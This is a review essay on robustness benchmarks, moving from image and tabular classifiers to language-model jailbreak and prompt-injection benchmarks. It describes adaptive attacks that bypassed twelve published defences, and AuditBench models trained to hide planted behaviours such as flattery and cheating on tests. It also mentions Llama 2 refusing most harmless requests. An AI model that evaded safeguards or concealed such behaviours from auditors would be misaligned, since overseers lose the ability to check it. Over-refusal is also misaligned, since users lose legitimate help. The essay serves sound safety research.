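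A more serious weakness is that Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended networks, which can be fooled by changes smaller than 8/255. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on 94% of images at 2/255 and on 56% at 1/255. RobustBench uses the 8/255 limit to compare networks trained to withstand changes of that size, and a limit of 1/255 would probably make it hard to tell them apart. A fairer test would run the detector on attacks against those robust networks, where an attacker can't simply choose a much smaller change.

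The main reply to Lorenz and colleagues is that a detector is itself a defence, so it has to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. None of the attacks in their experiment tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could add its score to the loss as a penalty, just as the attack on loans penalises broken rules. Simonetto and colleagues assert that adaptive attacks have defeated every kind of defence except those based on adversarial training. That is too sweeping, but the record of broken defences is a good reason to distrust a detector that has not been tested against such attacks.

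The loan results show how much an attacker's knowledge of a check can matter. The lender's validity check stopped every attack that did not account for it, so the ordinary TabTransformer network looked completely robust. Against attacks that accounted for the check, the network's accuracy fell to 7.9%. The Fourier detector might hold up better, but testing that would require an adaptive attack.

Lorenz and colleagues are still right that deployed systems often check their inputs and that RobustBench leaves such checks out. Their results support adding detection to the threat model for applications that use it, but they don't show that 8/255 is the wrong limit for comparing robust classifiers.

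### Which rankings carry over

Adversarial training is the clearest example of a defence that works beyond image models. It raised the RLN network's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 63.0% on loan data and from 10.8% to 56.2% on phishing addresses. *REPLICANT* describes it as one of the few defences against malware evasion that have consistently worked in tests.

Adversarial training is less dependable on tabular records than its reputation on images suggests. Simonetto and colleagues state that it improved robust accuracy in every case, but on loan data it lowered STG's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1%. TabNet stopped flagging bad loans. Only a fifth of the loans were bad, so a network that approved everyone could still get 80% of cases right, and the failure didn't show in overall accuracy. The same collapse would be obvious in overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of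 images in each class.

Methods of adding training data also ranked differently on images and on records. The best CIFAR-10 network trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images. On records, one of the simplest methods came first most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, ahead of several methods that generate new records. It mixes half the fields of one real record with half the fields of another from the same class. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the generators and the amounts of data differed so much.

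Some defences have no obvious counterpart for images. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that a detector can resist a set of program changes if its score never falls when an attacker makes them. This suits malware, where adding content to a program is much easier than removing working code. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) reported that adding engineered rules between features worked as well as retraining on adversarial examples. That result is in tension with the later claim in TabularBench that only defences based on adversarial training survive an informed attacker, although all three TabularBench researchers also worked on the earlier paper.

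Even two malware benchmarks can lead to different conclusions about whether detectors need a defence. In TabularBench, ordinary detectors kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under attack, but in EXE-Bench many detectors failed badly. TabularBench allowed limited changes to 24,222 calculated features, whereas in EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues edited the programs themselves and could add megabytes to them. The detectors also differed, so these results can't show which difference matters more. They do show that testing on the right kind of data isn't enough if the attacker's permitted changes are wrong.

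### Collections built for one domain

A public collection of models built for one domain can combine the advantages of custom and shared models. Its builders choose the data, rules and attacker to suit the problem, then publish the trained models so that others can attack them. TabularBench, for example, provides more than 200 models, a set of rules for each dataset and a single command that runs the standard attack.

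TabularBench also includes each architecture trained with and without adversarial training and with each kind of additional data, so a researcher can download two networks that differ in only one of these respects. RobustBench mostly lacks such pairs. However, TabularBench has only one trained network per combination, so a small gap between two networks may still be due to chance differences between training runs.

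The model with the highest robust accuracy on TabularBench can be a poor choice, because the benchmark measures robustness only on the class an attacker wants to disguise. A network that flags everything therefore gets a perfect score. In June 2024, the top botnet detector using the STG architecture had a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but only about 1.3% of its alarms were correct, and it classified 44% of all traffic correctly. The ranking also lists the last two figures, so a careful user can avoid such a model.

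Collections of models for new domains also lack the long record of attacks that makes some image models trustworthy. TabularBench's published scores rely on one combined attack, which its own team designed. Simonetto and colleagues also tried attacks with more steps and larger changes, and found that the best models for phishing addresses mostly held up against the longer searches. This evidence is useful, but it can't replace attempts by outsiders to break the models. TabularBench invites other researchers to submit new models and defences, and Croce and colleagues have invited specialists in language and malware to extend RobustBench to those fields.

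Suitable data is also hard to find. After an extensive search, Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that came from real applications, had two classes and included clear relationships between features.

In malware research, a lack of shared materials has already left a gap in the evidence. Ponte and colleagues had to leave adversarial training out of *EXE-Bench* because the fastest published method had taken 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 programs, and the attacks needed to repeat the training were unavailable or incomplete. Downloadable checkpoints would have let them test adversarially trained detectors without retraining. But those detectors would have been trained on different programs from the other 30 detectors, so a difference in robustness might have come from the data.

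## Shared targets for language-model defences

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Researchers who test defences against these attacks also have to choose between a model that others use and one of their own. But results from a shared language model are much less comparable than results from a shared image network.

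Two benchmarks ran GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's gradients, on the same downloadable model, Llama 2 7B Chat. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the attack succeeded on 31.8% of requests, while *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported 3%. Chao and colleagues noticed that their GCG figures were lower than earlier ones, and thought the main reasons were harder requests and a stricter judge, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful.

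### Which systems a later group can still run

HarmBench included 33 models, 24 of which were open models that anyone could download. Later researchers can run exactly the same weights as long as someone keeps a copy, though they may need their own hardware. According to OpenRouter's *Hugging Face* listing for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model from 2023, no hosting company has served the model through OpenRouter since 27 May 2025.

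Published defended checkpoints are the closest equivalent to the models in RobustBench. Mazeika and colleagues released one with HarmBench, trained with R2D2, their adaptation of adversarial training that uses GCG as the attacker. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved eight of them a little at each of 500 training steps. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, or 128 card-hours. Producing eight prompts from scratch at every step would have taken more than 1,300 card-hours.

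The weights for *zephyr_7b_r2d2* are still public on the Center for AI Safety's download page. The page has no description and lists no company that hosts the model, so later groups have to run it themselves and find the right settings in the paper and code. The file history dates part of the weights to 26 February 2024, which lets users check that they have the original version.

A second defended family came from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method changes the model's representations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If r is the original model's representation and r′ the defended model's, training reduces a weighted sum of

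$$\max\left(0,\cos(r(x_s), r'(x_s))\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \|r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\|_2 ,$$

where xₛ is a harmful text and xᵣ a harmless one. The first term pushes the representation of harmful text away from its original direction, so that the model can't continue it coherently. The second keeps the representation of harmless text the same.

Zou and colleagues used the R2D2 checkpoint as a baseline for circuit breakers, so they didn't have to retrain the older defence. Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the rate of harmful answers was 31.7% for R2D2 and 9.8% for a Mistral 7B model with circuit breakers. But the two models differ in more than the defence, because R2D2 started from Mistral's base model, while the circuit breakers were added to a version already trained to follow instructions. R2D2 did better on two of the nine attacks, including GCG, the one it was trained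 against.

Even R2D2's apparent effect on conversational ability depends on which paper a reader uses. On MT-Bench, which tests this ability, Mazeika and colleagues report a score of 6.0 out of 10 for R2D2 and 6.5 for the ordinary Mistral 7B Instruct model. Zou and colleagues also report 6.0 for R2D2, but 7.6 for the ordinary model. The defence therefore seems to lower the score by 0.5 points in the first paper and 1.6 in the second.

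Hosted commercial models are the hardest to retest. Chao and colleagues used two dated versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-Preview, but these can be retested only while OpenAI still serves them. The team found that one popular jailbreak failed on every request to both models and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it. If so, the failure is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new attack. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that companies update many such models without notice and may add filters around them, so outsiders don't know exactly what they are testing.

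JailbreakBench stores the attack prompts and the models' answers. After a company retires a model, researchers can still score its old answers with a new judge, but they can't test a new attack on it.

### How two benchmarks tried to standardise the tests

Before HarmBench, researchers had used at least nine different evaluation setups, and their comparisons rarely overlapped. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate of a method g on a model f, for a harmful behaviour y, as

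$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),y\right).$$

Here x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, and f_T produces an answer of T tokens (pieces of words). The judge c gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For an image classifier, the last step only checks whether the label is right.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the answer length alone could move the attack success rate by up to 30% with older judges that searched answers for fixed phrases. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both fixed answer length and other settings, but at different values.

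| Setting | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 110 include an image | 100 |
| Length of answer | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | Llama 3 70B, with written instructions |
| Models in the first release | 33 | 4 |
| Attacks | 18 methods run by the team | Four at first, with others invited |

Scores from HarmBench and JailbreakBench can't be compared directly, even though 27% of JailbreakBench's requests came from HarmBench and a related competition.

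The benchmarks also deal with overfitting differently. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 requests for development and forbid tuning on the other 410. Chao and colleagues forbid entrants to use the benchmark's judge while developing a method, and may check submissions by hand for answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, is another source of difference. Chao and colleagues fix it for each model because changing it can make results vary widely. They also stop attackers from altering it or writing the beginning of the model's answer. Zou and colleagues allowed attackers to write the beginning of the answer, which makes them much stronger. On Llama 3 8B without circuit breakers, that kind of attack succeeded on 84.9% of requests, compared with 12.4% for plain requests.

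A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Part of Llama 2's good record against some attacks may therefore come from excessive caution.

HarmBench remained in use in 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) presents it as a standardised framework, and researchers can download its judges from the Center for AI Safety's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* page. But they have become less willing to rely on a single judge.

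### How much the judge changes the score

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 answers. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for a judge that looks for fixed phrases to 90.7% for Llama 3 70B. HarmBench's judge agreed on only 78.3%, partly because it often flagged harmless answers. In a small check for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the same judge agreed with people on 82.0%, so its accuracy also depends on the answers it assesses.

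Agreement alone doesn't show how far a judge distorts the success rate. That depends on its precision, the share of flagged answers that people also call harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags. On any one set of answers,

$$\text{measured ASR}=\text{ASR according to people}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} .$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured the precision and recall of jailbreak judges on 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged about 117 answers for every 100 that were harmful. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The model with the lowest recall would flag only about seven answers for every 100 harmful ones, so a badly broken defence would look almost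 perfect.

Newer judges haven't removed the problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart on two of the target models. Judges can also fail in ways that favour particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether new attacks really succeed more often or just produce more answers that judges wrongly flag.

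Judging whether an attack succeeded is a bigger problem for language models than for images, because sharing the target doesn't remove it. If a team compares two attacks on the same checkpoint with the same judge, the judge may still be more lenient with the kind of answer that one attack produces. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, so it reports its results under several judges. Part of the disagreement arises because the judges in common use were built around different definitions of a successful jailbreak (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026). Averaging their results would mix those definitions, so it is better to report each judge's results separately and have people label a sample of the answers.

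### Twelve published defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign, for example, and averaged 3.8% or 9.8% for the circuit-breaker models, depending on the base model. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for two others, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, when they used only the fixed attacks supplied with a benchmark.

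| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains internal representations | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on examples of injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on examples of injections | 96% |
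| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a dummy task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with a second run | 95% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's evaluation procedure, so the requests, goals and measures of success differ. MELON's figure also depended on what the attacker knew. It was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The twelve defences aren't a random sample of published ones either, since the team chose them to cover several approaches.

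A rate near 100% also doesn't mean an ordinary user would get past the defence on the first try. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and PIGuard still stopped 29% of the adapted attacks. But the results contradict any claim that these defences resist a determined attacker. Faulty judges can't explain the results, because the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

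They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In image research, by contrast, a standard program usually finds better attacks than people do. RobustBench can rerun AutoAttack on every new entry, but no one can repeat a 500-person competition under identical conditions. A language-model defence that survives the best available program may therefore have passed a much weaker test than an image network that survives AutoAttack.

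Public weights helped outsiders start checking the circuit-breaker defence sooner. Within about a month of the original paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that the defence's robustness might be overestimated. The researchers thanked the original team for its code and pretrained models, which had considerably reduced their work.

### Has any defence earned the same trust?

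None of the defences considered here is as well established as the best-known adversarially trained image networks. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost less than two points of robust accuracy in its first three years. Attacks on the circuit-breaker defence initially succeeded less than 10% of the time on average, but about 16 months later they succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests.

R2D2 is the closest in design to adversarial training on images, which Nasr and colleagues note works only when the attacks are optimised during training. R2D2 does optimise its attacks during training, but it was not one of their twelve targets. Zou and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, while TAP-Transfer, which uses prompts from another language model, succeeded 68.7% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that R2D2 improved robustness less against attacks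 unlike GCG.

The comparison with image networks is somewhat unfair to language models, because image networks are considered robust on the basis of a narrow test and can fail badly outside it. R2D2 may likewise be robust to attacks like those in its training but have little robustness to others. But image researchers have agreed to compare networks under the narrow threat model, while chatbot users can type anything.

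Rando and colleagues think the problem is harder to define for language models than for images. On images, limiting the change to each pixel to a value such as 8/255 ensures that the correct label stays the same. There is no natural limit on an attacker's text, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was. The goal is also vague, since people disagree about which answers are harmful. And if a defence filters answers with a program much like the judge that scores them, it can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

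Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are naturally messier. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than making image classifiers robust, because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. They respond that an attacker can express the same knowledge in many ways, including as a series of harmless-looking questions. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but distinguish this from resisting worst-case attacks.

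They propose separating the two kinds of research. A demonstration that a deployed system can cause clear harm is useful even without a precise measure. Researchers who want to compare methods should define a smaller problem, for example by limiting attacks to a prefix of fixed length. A defence could then accumulate test results under that limit, as image networks did under 8/255, though those results would be weak evidence of how it performs against attackers who ignore the limit.

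Success is already easier to measure for prompt injection. If the attacker wants an AI agent to send an email, a program can check whether it was sent, so no judge is needed. The attacker's text still has no natural limit, but two teams testing the same agent can at least agree on what counts as a success.

Researchers can use a model whose defence has already been broken, like an undefended image network, to detect a faulty attack but not to rank the strongest ones. For example, an adapted attack reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, so an attack that reaches only 10% under the same rules is weak or has a bug.

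### Shared models with planted behaviours

AI developers also want to find hidden behaviours that nobody intended, such as favouring one country. To test auditing methods, researchers plant hidden behaviours in models, as others have planted faults in image classifiers. If they release the models, other groups can use the same targets and know which behaviours were planted.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and cheating on programming tests. They planted each one using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four models per behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)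 used only examples of good concealment. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised examples of confession and usually produced better concealment.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, used one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. With ten guesses, the auditor could sometimes succeed by luck, especially when the hidden behaviour was a common fault such as flattery, so scoring the same guesses on a model with nothing planted would be a useful control.

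With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which makes the model continue text written by a helper model, raised this to 58.0%. Its success rate was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. A method that makes a model write documents has an obvious advantage when the model learned its behaviour from documents.

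Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits in the easiest group of models, trained with documents and SFT, and 22.2% in the hardest, trained with conversations and KTO. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that planted its behaviours only through documents would have recommended tools that barely help on the other models. Ghamizi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they changed the image network used with a selection metric.

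Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all from the SFT groups, so tuning may explain some of the advantage in the easier groups. It can't explain all of it, because half of those 12 were trained on conversations, and the tools helped much less on models trained that way.

Tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only its text. On models trained on documents and with SFT, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models trained with KTO they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. This was partly because the agent often followed false leads from noisy tools. A different agent might use the same tools better, so these scores depend on both the tool and the agent.

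Releasing the models is especially useful because human auditors can't repeat such a test on the same model once they know the answer. A new AI agent can start without that knowledge, at least until descriptions of the 14 behaviours appear in its training data.

### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in the models its team built.

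*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes tests for this problem (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour). One measures how well a classifier can tell the model organism's written reasoning from the original model's on ordinary maths problems, where a score of 50% means it can't. Another measures what percentage of the words decoded from the difference in the two models' internal activity relate to the planted behaviour, and 0% is ideal. A model that fails the second test gives an unfair advantage to methods that examine internal activity. Passing both tests rules out two obvious signs that the behaviour was planted, but doesn't show that it resembles a natural one.

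Planted behaviours can also be too hard to find. A natural fault such as flattery may appear in everyday conversation because nobody trained the model to conceal it, whereas AuditBench's models were trained not to disclose their planted behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), ten kinds of prompt-based test drew out the hidden behaviour no more often from models that had it than from controls. This shows that such tests can miss a planted behaviour, but without natural faults for comparison, it doesn't show which kind is harder to find.

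The planted behaviour may also be fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier findings that further training on harmless, unrelated data removes most planted behaviours. A group that downloads a model with a planted behaviour and trains it further should therefore check that the behaviour is still there before concluding that an auditing method missed it.

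The same paper mentions a more natural alternative, using models that their developers have censored. Such a model may have learned facts that it does not state, and an auditor can check its answers against public sources. These models are better suited to studying hidden knowledge than hidden goals, but researchers can use them to test whether tools that do well on AuditBench also work on something nobody planted for the experiment.
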